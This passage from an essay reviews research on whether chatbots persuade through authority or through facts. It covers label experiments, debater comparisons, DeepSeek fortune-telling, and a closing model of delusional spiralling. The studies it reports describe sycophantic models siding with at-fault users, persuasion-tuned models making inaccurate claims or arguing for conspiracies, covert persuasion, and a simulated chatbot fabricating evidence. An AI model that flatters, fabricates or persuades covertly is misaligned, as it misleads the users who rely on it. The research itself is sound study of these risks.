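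In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but some readers were told it came from an expert AI model, some were told it came from a human policy expert, and some were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average.

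Messages with the AI label were 1.0 points less persuasive than those with the human label (interval −2.9 to 0.8) and 0.1 points more persuasive than those with no label (−1.7 to 2.0). The comparison with no label is more useful for judging authority. Labelling the author as an expert AI added two points at most, in a study where the message itself added nearly ten. However, people who saw no label may have formed their own ideas about the author, as 31 per cent of them thought it was an AI and 39 per cent thought it was a human.

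When Gallegos and colleagues looked only at people who had believed the label, the human expert's advantage over the AI grew to 1.8 points (−0.1 to 3.7), a borderline result. Older people were also less persuaded by messages labeled as AI than by those labeled as human. The AI label seems to have a small negative effect here, if any.

Older research found similar results. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

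### Experiments in which the label matters

Some experiments find a difference, mostly in favour of humans. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied a final sample of 554 people in the US and Britain with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Some knew they were discussing a COVID conspiracy theory with an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and 12.9 points with the human ones, a difference of 5.9 (2.6 to 9.2).

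Expertise can't easily explain this, because none of the supposed humans had any medical standing. Neutrality seems to have mattered, since participants considered the human more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap. The result fits Boyer's idea that people believe a source more when it has no stake in the answer, but not the idea that people see chatbots as such a source, at least among vaccine sceptics in 2025 or 2026. The measured gap may be too large, though, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more credulous group under the human label.

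In an experiment reported in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025), participants discussed a false or unsupported belief with ChatGPT, and 29 per cent reversed their position. The partner was labelled as ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. Participants changed their beliefs more if they thought they were talking to a human expert, but not if they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, so they granted authority to the expert rather than the chatbot. In health communication, too, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports that labelling corrections of misinformation "AI-written" made them less persuasive, and that strong arguments only partly made up for this.

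Experiments on everyday opinions suggest the opposite. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes studies he ran with his colleague Jung in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against whatever view they started with. People who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than people who thought they were talking to a human.

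The oracle comparison predicts a label effect in this direction, but the reason has little to do with people thinking AI is wise. Tomaino found that people see AI as hard to persuade, either because it has no real opinions or because its makers have set them. They therefore see little point in arguing, so they don't rehearse their own case. A woman who wouldn't bother to argue with ChatGPT about her boyfriend might give way to it without thinking that it knew best.

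The AI label may therefore lower both people's trust and their resistance to persuasion. Which effect is stronger could depend on the topic. People who distrust vaccines have reasons to be wary of a technology company's product, whereas little is at stake in deciding when to go jogging. Experiments by Lu and Tormala are consistent with the effect on resistance. Stanford Graduate School of Business's account, *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, reports that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought the message came from an AI, though this does not mean they adopted that view.

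Another way to test the source's role is to damage its reputation. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The stronger version of this warning reduced ChatGPT's influence by 28 per cent (16 to 40 per cent). Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 22 per cent fully reversed their view after the warning, compared with 34 per cent without it.

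The people who read the warning wrote more and argued more. That matches Tomaino's account, since people who argue back are harder to persuade. It also means ChatGPT had different objections to answer, so the two groups didn't read quite the same words. Still, this is good evidence that perceived neutrality contributes to a chatbot's influence. Since some participants probably didn't believe the warning, perceived neutrality may account for more than a quarter of that influence.

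### More claims and less accuracy

If the label explains so little, chatbots must persuade mostly through what they write. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the message to the individual or using a larger model made less difference.

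These methods worked by getting the models to use more information. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) calls this a trade-off. Presumably a model that has to produce more claims includes less accurate ones.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters across 18,978 typed conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale,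 compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0, interval −1.7 to 1.6). This cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The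 number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. (Figures based on group averages make the relationship look tighter than it would be for individual conversations.)

Nobody told the participants whether their partner was an AI, but they could easily have guessed from replies of nearly 300 words produced in under a second, so authority can't be ruled out as an explanation. Slowing the AI down also made it seem more human, so it may have lost some of a machine's authority along with its extra facts. However, human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, which a machine's authority can't explain.

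The AI could also change what people did. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and on average they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI than after an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased donations by only 7 pence. But changing behaviour may require different arguments from changing opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as showing that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to act.

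Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Arguments can persuade people even when the claims in them are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People who heard the case for the conspiracy found the AI more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who heard the case against it. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy.

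### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, participants had a conversation meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

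Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force anyone to have a persuasive conversation. Earlier that month, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments.

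The result probably reflects users' exposure to the chatbot's arguments more than the authority they grant it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may seldom mention economic policy, which would give the chatbot few chances to argue about it. The result does count against the idea that people gradually absorb the opinions of a chatbot they use every day. But that idea isn't the best account of oracle use, in which the user brings up the subject herself and asks for a judgement, as the woman with the boyfriend does.

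### Facts taken on trust

Even when a chatbot changes minds through evidence, its authority matters, because a fact that the listener can't check is evidence only if he trusts the speaker to have got it right. In *Just the Facts*, the chatbot claimed that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge. Suppose a man is 80 per cent sure that the landing was a hoax, because the flag seems to wave in the photographs. He would drop to 50 per cent if he were certain about the rod, but stay at 80 if he thought the chatbot had made it up.

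Suppose he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the chatbot has accurate information about the rod and a 10 per cent chance that it made the information up. He should end at 53 per cent (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80). He would also end at 53 if he thought he was talking to a human expert and trusted the expert equally. An experimenter would find that the label had no effect, although the whole fall of 27 points depended on trust. If he had thought there was only a 20 per cent chance that the source had accurate information, he would have ended at 74.

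Some arguments require less trust. The same chatbot argued that thousands of people would have had to keep a fake moon landing secret for over 50 years, and the user can judge for himself how likely that is. But in the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, only about 4 per cent of the AI's claims were such inferences, while 47 per cent were specific factual claims. Participants in the debating study seem to have taken such factual claims largely on trust. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

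Labels do matter when people's reason to believe the content depends on its origin. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A fact about a flagpole could be true whoever wrote it down, but a photograph persuades people as a record of something that happened, so it loses most of its value as evidence once they learn that it was AI-generated.

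The label experiments therefore show that chatbots have little or no more authority than a human who says the same things. People may still grant chatbots authority, but the trust involved looks fairly ordinary, like the trust they give anyone who seems well informed, and it doesn't require divination or charisma. Chatbots benefit from this trust more than most people can because they can supply many relevant facts quickly.

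It is unclear how far these findings apply to personal questions, since most of the studies concern politics or conspiracy theories. A chatbot has a great deal of information about the moon landing but little about the woman's boyfriend beyond what she has typed in. If chatbots persuade mostly through facts, one should be less able to persuade her than to persuade the man who doubts the landing. But it can still tell her things she can't easily check, such as that people who read their partners' messages rarely stop, or tell her what she hopes to hear. Tomaino's studies, on everyday matters of opinion, may be the closest to her situation, and in them the AI label made people easier to persuade.

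## Whether a machine people do not understand seems wiser

The label experiments varied what people thought they were talking to, but not how well they understood it. If Keane and Tewari are right that opacity gives AI authority, people who understand a chatbot less should believe it more. On the earned-trust view, they should believe it equally or less.

A chatbot can seem mysterious for several reasons. Its mechanism is opaque to everyone, so even an engineer who helped train ChatGPT can't fully trace why it told a woman to leave her boyfriend. Its makers may also describe it in mysterious language, which they could do even for a machine that is fully understood. Or the user may not know things about AI that other people know. But someone who imagines that OpenAI's staff wrote a rule for each kind of break-up knows very little about chatbots and doesn't find them mysterious, while the engineer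 knows a great deal, including that nobody can fully explain the chatbot's answer.

### People who know less about AI

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) tested people's knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions and measured their receptivity, meaning how inclined they were to use AI or to prefer it to a human. The table compares people who scored one standard deviation below average with people who scored one above. A positive gap means those who knew less were more receptive to AI.

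| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments (1 to 5) | 0.4 |
| 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months (1 to 5) | 0.4 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human at five tasks, such as creating a recipe (1 to 7) | 0.9 |
| 1,000 online participants | Openness to AI products in general (1 to 7) | 0.2 |
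| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human at 26 tasks (1 to 7) | 0.4 |
| Consumer panel, tasks that seem to need human qualities | Preference for AI over a human (1 to 7) | 0.7 |
| Consumer panel, tasks that don't | Preference for AI over a human (1 to 7) | −0.5 |

The last two rows come from one study of 1,006 people. Some rated tasks like writing an opinionated editorial, and the others rated tasks like fact-checking a news outlet's sources. For tasks like fact-checking, people who knew more about AI were more enthusiastic about AI.

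Another study compared 27 countries. In a country with twice as much AI "talent", the share of people who agreed with favourable statements about AI was about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 after adjusting for human development. But the talent index counts things like AI jobs and programming activity, which are a poor guide to what ordinary citizens know.

Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. Someone who can't see how a program could judge a joke without a sense of humour may be awed that it does. People with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In the nationally representative sample, however, seeing AI as magical accounted for only about 10 to 30 per cent of the link between knowledge and receptivity. In the study of 1,000 online participants,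 seeing AI as magical and feeling awe at it could together account for the whole link, but the link was much weaker.

These findings are correlational, because the researchers measured people's knowledge without trying to change it. Someone might call AI magical because she already enjoys using it. Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern. A person who ticks boxes at random gets a low test score and an average rating near the middle of the scale. That rating will make her look keener on AI than attentive people if most attentive people prefer a human, and less keen if most prefer AI. Most of the studies used attention checks, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

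The results also fit the divination view poorly, because people can be receptive to AI without believing it. In the one study that measured both, people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, but they thought it less capable and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. Someone who wants AI to write her a funny story but doubts that it is very capable isn't treating it as an oracle.

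Ignorance can also raise trust by making a chatbot seem ordinary. In interviews in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*, by CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, people often assumed that chatbots had "read" and "understood" the links they cited, as a person would, so they expected the answers to match the sources. They were mistaken about how chatbots work, but the process they imagined was not mysterious.

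### Teaching people how chatbots work

If ignorance causes people to trust AI, teaching them about it should reduce their trust. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 141 people played the part of a language model going through training, while a control group of 133 did something else. Those who played the model then reported knowing more about AI, by a little over half a standard deviation. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's fell almost as much, from 4.91 to 4.54.

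Trust fell in both groups, and the paper suggests this may be because both activities covered AI's limitations. Learning how models are made seems to have added little to the drop. But the experiment measured general trust, and people's willingness to believe a particular answer might still have changed.

Courses in AI literacy usually explain how the systems work and also warn students against trusting them too readily, so it is hard to tell which part produced the results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how students managed their use of a language model in science exercises. The workshop explained how such models generate text, but it also told students why they shouldn't accept fluent answers uncritically, and that warning alone might have produced the improvement.

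Teaching people how to write prompts can also improve the advice they get from a chatbot. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. After prompt training, the assistant's advice copied their mistakes less often, although some mistakes still spread. People who understand chatbots may therefore have better reasons to trust the answers they get.

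### Horoscopes, personality tests and AI

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether people believe AI in the way they believe horoscopes. The 238 participants gave the date, hour and place of their birth, took a short personality test and played a game in which they invested $10,000 of pretend money. They then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI analysis of how they had played.

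In fact, the predictions were generic. Half of the participants read three times that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read three times that they were impulsive and would do worse. All participants rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for how valid, reliable, useful and personal it seemed.

People found the predictions fairly convincing. In the paper's reference group, women with bachelor's degrees, the AI's flattering prediction scored about 5.1 for validity. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower than AI, and the personality test scored about the same as AI. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 points lower than flattering ones, so flattery mattered more than the source.

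People who believed one source also tended to believe the others. With other traits held constant, each extra point of belief in the astrological prediction was associated with 0.31 points more belief in the AI prediction, and each extra point of belief in the personality test was associated with 0.46 points more. Lee and colleagues call belief in AI predictions a "rational superstition".

The study's design could also explain why the ratings rose and fell together. In the published examples, the three predictions have different openings but then make the same claims in almost the same words, so a man who thinks he is sensible with money has reason to agree with all three. Each participant also received either three flattering predictions or three unflattering ones, which would by itself produce this pattern. The paper's list of controls for this analysis doesn't include whether the predictions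 were flattering.

People who believed more in the paranormal also believed more in the AI. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about things like psychics, unlucky numbers and heaven rated the AI's prediction about 0.4 points more valid. But paranormal belief raised ratings of the personality test by about as much, so these people may simply be readier to agree with statements about themselves. People who viewed AI more positively believed its prediction more, as did people more interested in their own investing, while older and more conscientious people believed all three sources less. Lee and colleagues detected no effect of analytic thinking on how valid the predictions seemed. How familiar people said they were with the sources made no detectable difference either, which is some evidence that ignorance does not explain why people believed the predictions.

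The experiment can't show whether mysterious language makes people believe AI. The AI's prediction opened with a passage about turning clicks and "digital whispers" into a map of future choices, and nobody saw a plainly worded version.

### Acting as if the AI already knows

Nobody appears to have repeated Lee's experiment directly. The closest later work is *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), which also told people that an AI had predicted their behaviour but gave them a choice with real money. It adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1, and Box B holds either $3 or nothing. Participants may take both boxes or only Box B. They are told that the AI put $3 in Box B if it predicted they would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted they would take both. Since the contents are already fixed, taking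 both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

In the largest of three experiments with this game, between 42 and 45 per cent of people left the dollar behind when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15 per cent when a random process had filled the box. No AI had predicted anything, and the researchers said nothing about how accurate the supposed AI was.

People put the AI's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average, which is too low to justify leaving the dollar. If a participant treats her own decision as a sign of what the AI predicted, taking only Box B is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 on average, and taking both boxes is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. Box B alone is worth more only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. People who left the dollar also rated the AI about as accurate as people who took it, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't be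 the whole explanation.

This is good evidence that telling people an AI has predicted their behaviour changes what they do, even when the AI has no track record. That counts somewhat against the earned-trust view, although people may have relied on what they knew about AI from elsewhere. The result doesn't show that the AI's opacity caused the change. In a further experiment with imagined situations, such as a job interview, 37 per cent made the equivalent choice when a human expert had predicted it, compared with 27 per cent for an AI and 11 per cent with no prediction. People seem to have responded to the idea that a person or a machine could foresee their choice.

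Naito and Shirado also found that people with higher AI literacy were more likely to leave the dollar behind, the opposite of the pattern in Tully's results. The analysis was exploratory, and their literacy measure included how people use AI, so the result may partly reflect experience. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to AI because they don't understand it.

### Sources of AI authority in India

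In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459 before ChatGPT's release. About 79 per cent of survey respondents indicated that they accepted AI's decisions. The researchers concluded that people treated AI's influence over them as legitimate without adequate evidence of what it could do. They saw this in four attitudes: faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Forgiveness and self-blame resemble the secondary elaborations of the Azande, since a user who blames herself for a bad result need not doubt the machine.

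An earlier study, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), reports that AI gained credence because people associated it with being "neutral" and "human-free", which is close to Boyer's idea of detachment. Many respondents also said that people saw public-sector AI as a way to overcome old inefficiencies in delivering resources. AI may have looked good mainly by comparison with the officials it was supposed to replace.

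The same study found a great deal of opacity in India, much of it ordinary secrecy. Researchers and civil society groups couldn't get the data and documentation they needed to assess important systems. High trust coexisted with this secrecy, but that is no reason to think the secrecy produced the trust. The secrecy may only have kept people from learning about the systems' failures.

Trust in AI still seems to be high among Indians who are online. Ipsos (2026) reports that 63 per cent of its Indian respondents fully trusted AI to deliver without needing to verify the output, and 80 per cent trusted it not to discriminate. Ipsos presents these results under the heading "Trust, but Verify", which does not fit the first figure well.

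### Explanations and visible reasoning

Experiments mostly find that people believe a chatbot more when it shows some reasoning, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they believed it because they couldn't see how it reached its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that even incorrect explanations often make a system seem more reliable, and that users tend to go by how plausible the reasoning sounds. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, ChatGPT's advice was just as effective without an argument, but so was a human adviser's, so the result does little to support a theory specific to machines.

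Sources work differently from explanations because users can check them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, sources increased people's reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced their reliance on wrong ones. The earned-trust view predicts this. But sources help only if people read them well. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when they barely supported the answer. Similarly, some of the physicians who used CORA kept its mistakes because they thought its sources supported them.

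Making the evidence easier to see may change people's stated trust in a model more than their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for asking a model about research papers, which showed the model's claims alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less than when they used an ordinary interface, but the study detected no change in how much they relied on it. With so few people, it could have missed a moderate change. Several participants also did little editing in the time they had, so they may have noticed problems without fixing them.

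Keane could reply that none of these experiments removed the opacity he has in mind, since a chatbot's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. But the engineer and the novice use the same untraceable machine, so opacity alone can't explain why only one of them defers to it. To test whether opacity raises a chatbot's authority for everyone, researchers would need to compare two systems that give identical answers and tell users which one can be traced, and nobody seems to have run that experiment.

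## What mistakes, repeated questions and flattery do to belief

In most experiments so far, people used a chatbot for a single session. A woman who consults ChatGPT about her boyfriend every week will sometimes catch it in a mistake or get a different answer from last time, and it will often tell her that she is right. Some of the best evidence on how a chatbot's authority changes with repeated use comes from people who use chatbots to tell fortunes and discuss the results in public.

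### Fortune-telling with DeepSeek

In early 2025 many young people in China began asking DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, to tell their fortunes. For *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 23,340 comments about this from the social media platform Xiaohongshu and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. A typical user gave DeepSeek the date and hour of her birth, told it to act as a master of Bazi (Chinese fortune-telling based on time of birth) and asked about love, work or an exam.

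About 43 per cent of the comments expressed belief in the readings and 18 per cent expressed disbelief. The rest were neutral or unclear, so believers wrote 71 per cent of the comments that took a side. That last figure doesn't apply to Chinese people in general, because those who think fortune-telling is nonsense seldom read such posts.

When a reading failed, some users blamed their prompt and looked for a better one. On most topics, 10 to 25 per cent of the comments asked for or offered prompts. Other users complained that DeepSeek had drawn up their birth chart wrongly. Neither complaint counts against Bazi itself, much as the Azande's excuses for a failed verdict left their trust in the oracle intact. Blaming the prompt also excuses DeepSeek. But a user who calls DeepSeek useless because it can't draw up a Bazi chart is treating it as an incompetent diviner and defending the authority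 of the tradition.

Many users tested the readings by asking DeepSeek the same question in separate chats or by comparing its answer with those of Gemini and ChatGPT. One decided that a reading "should be accurate" because three models gave roughly the same one, while another gave up after "three tries, three different answers". This looks more like withholding trust until it is earned than like awe.

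Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, found more doubt. Of the 1,045 posts they studied, 28 per cent expressed trust in the readings, 36 per cent were sceptical and 6 per cent were outright distrustful. Yet 61 per cent were positive about the practice, so people can evidently enjoy a reading they don't quite believe. One user they interviewed said it was a "crutch" while she prepared for an exam, but that she didn't think it was real.

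Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 users and concluded that readings rarely changed their initial beliefs or decisions. Seventeen of them rated their confidence in some outcome, such as having a paper accepted, before and after a new reading. Their ratings changed by 9.5 points out of 100 on average, and five people's didn't change at all. Nobody gave two ratings without a reading in between, so part of that change may be ordinary variation between ratings.

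The effects people described were mostly on their outlook or the timing of their decisions. One participant who was miserable at work followed the chatbot's suggestion to treat office life as an "observation game" and found office politics less draining afterwards. Another, who was strongly considering resigning, stayed after the chatbot advised against leaving in 2025. Lin and colleagues count this as a change in timing, not direction, although timing is most of the decision for someone considering whether to resign now. They also note that the advice matched worries the participant already had.

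### Why the readings seem accurate

One commenter found it scary that DeepSeek seemed to know about their father's heart disease. Li and colleagues attribute such impressions largely to the Barnum effect, people's tendency to see themselves in vague statements. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in 1949 by giving every student in a class the same personality sketch. Most of them thought it described them well. A statement like "you are more sensitive than you let on" fits nearly everyone, and the reader thinks of an occasion that seems to prove it.

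A guess about a father's heart disease is more specific, but specific guesses can also impress people if there are enough of them. If a reading contains 15 guesses, each with a one in ten chance of being true of any given user, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 per cent. About four in five users could then report a striking success, although the reading contained no information about them.

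Users are also more likely to report a success than a failure. Hong, one of Li's co-authors, made this point about older oracles. Social media probably strengthens the effect, because a dull or mistaken reading makes a poor post. If satisfied users were four times as likely to comment as disappointed ones, believers could write 71 per cent of the comments that took a side even if only 38 per cent of users were satisfied.

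### How people react to a chatbot's mistakes

Excuses help an oracle keep its authority after it fails, but research on computer forecasts once suggested that people are less forgiving of machines. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. It doesn't seem to apply fully to chatbots, since people still consult them even though most users have caught one in a mistake.

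*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, had affected their trust. Forty-nine per cent said their trust hadn't changed, 20 per cent said it had fallen slightly and 31 per cent described a significant loss. Some of the last group had apparently not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. Many users trusted a chatbot for some purposes and not others, as the earned-trust view predicts. But what people say about their trust may not match what they do. One user who had become suspicious said they still used ChatGPT as much as ever.

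Jones and colleagues measured what people did. In their experiment with feedback, students who disagreed with the chatbot that was always wrong gave way 56 per cent of the time in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth. The figure rose to 61 per cent in the fifth, which was about a question the student had been unsure of. After seeing the chatbot fail, students were more willing to defend answers they felt sure of, but most still gave way when they were unsure, as people who ask a chatbot for a verdict usually are.

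In another of their experiments, some people got advice from a chatbot and others from a fellow participant. People followed the chatbot's advice 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. A mixed record, compared with a perfect one, hurt the chatbot more than it hurt the human adviser. That could be a trace of algorithm aversion, though people still trusted the chatbot more overall.

### What a flatterer's agreement is worth

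Mistakes can lower a chatbot's authority only if users notice them, and a mistake is hard to notice when it agrees with what the user already thinks.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her boyfriend has lost interest in her. She expects ChatGPT to affirm 95 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones. She asks it whether he has lost interest, and it says he has. The likelihood ratio is 95/5 = 19, so her confidence rises from 50 to 95 per cent. The next day she asks again and gets the same answer. If she counts the second reply as independent evidence, her odds become 19 × 19 = 361 to 1, and she is 99.7 per cent sure.

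The general rule for n independent replies is:

odds after n agreements = starting odds × (chance it agrees if the claim is true / chance it agrees if false)ⁿ

If ChatGPT would have agreed with her whether or not the claim was true, the ratio in brackets is 1, and so is any power of it. She should still give the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, however many times ChatGPT agrees.

Real chatbots are somewhere in between. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. Even if the models also sided with every poster who really was in the right, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.51, or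 just under 2. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is in the right should therefore raise that to no more than 66 per cent when such a model sides with her.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. The model cleared both parties of blame in 25 per cent of the conflicts when it had no special instructions, and in 63 per cent when it was instructed to flatter. So if the woman and her boyfriend each described the same row in separate chats, there might be a fair chance that the model would clear them both.

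### Asking again, or asking another model

A second reply is worth less than it seems even when the chatbot isn't flattering anyone. It comes from the same model with the same training, and usually answers the same one-sided account. Suppose ChatGPT really is 95 per cent reliable, but its second reply simply repeats the first nine times out of ten and is a fresh judgement the other time. The likelihood ratio for the second agreement is then

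(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.995 / 0.905 ≈ 1.1

and the woman should go from 95 to 95.4 per cent, not to 99.7.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem with numerical answers. Fifteen small models made repeated rough estimates of quantities. A model's answers to one question varied around a wrong value, so averaging more of them could remove the variation but not the error. Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

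Other studies confirm that one model is a poor source of a second opinion on another's answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models are more likely to share their mistakes, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

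*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when ten models acted as judges, their votes carried about as much evidence as those of three and a half independent judges, even when all ten agreed. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, ten independent votes for the same answer would justify 99.98 per cent confidence in it, but three and a half would justify only about 95 per cent.

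This applies to the fortune-tellers on Xiaohongshu who compared models. DeepSeek and Gemini have presumably learned Bazi from similar texts, so their agreement about someone's career luck mostly shows that they apply the rules in the same way. Disagreement is more informative, because opposite answers can't both be right. The users who stopped believing after contradictory readings had better reason than those who took comfort in consistent ones.

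People can also repeat a question to get the answer they want. Li and colleagues cite research on users who reword a request until the chatbot produces a fortune they like. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to stay or leave, hoping to hear "stay". If it says "stay" half the time whatever the facts, she has an 88 per cent chance of hearing it at least once in three tries (1 − 0.5³).

Arguing with the chatbot has a similar effect. When Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly challenge GPT-5.4-mini's answers to factual questions, 60 per cent of its final answers were right. When the model was told to put accuracy before agreement, 82 per cent were right. If a user argues a chatbot into agreeing, its agreement is very little evidence that the user is right.

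### A model of delusional spiralling

Some people come out of long conversations with a chatbot convinced of outlandish things. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was living in a false universe. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use simulated conversations to argue that this could happen even to a perfectly logical user.

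Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 60 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth.
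3. The chatbot reports one piece. Some of the time it picks at random and reports honestly. The rest of the time it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

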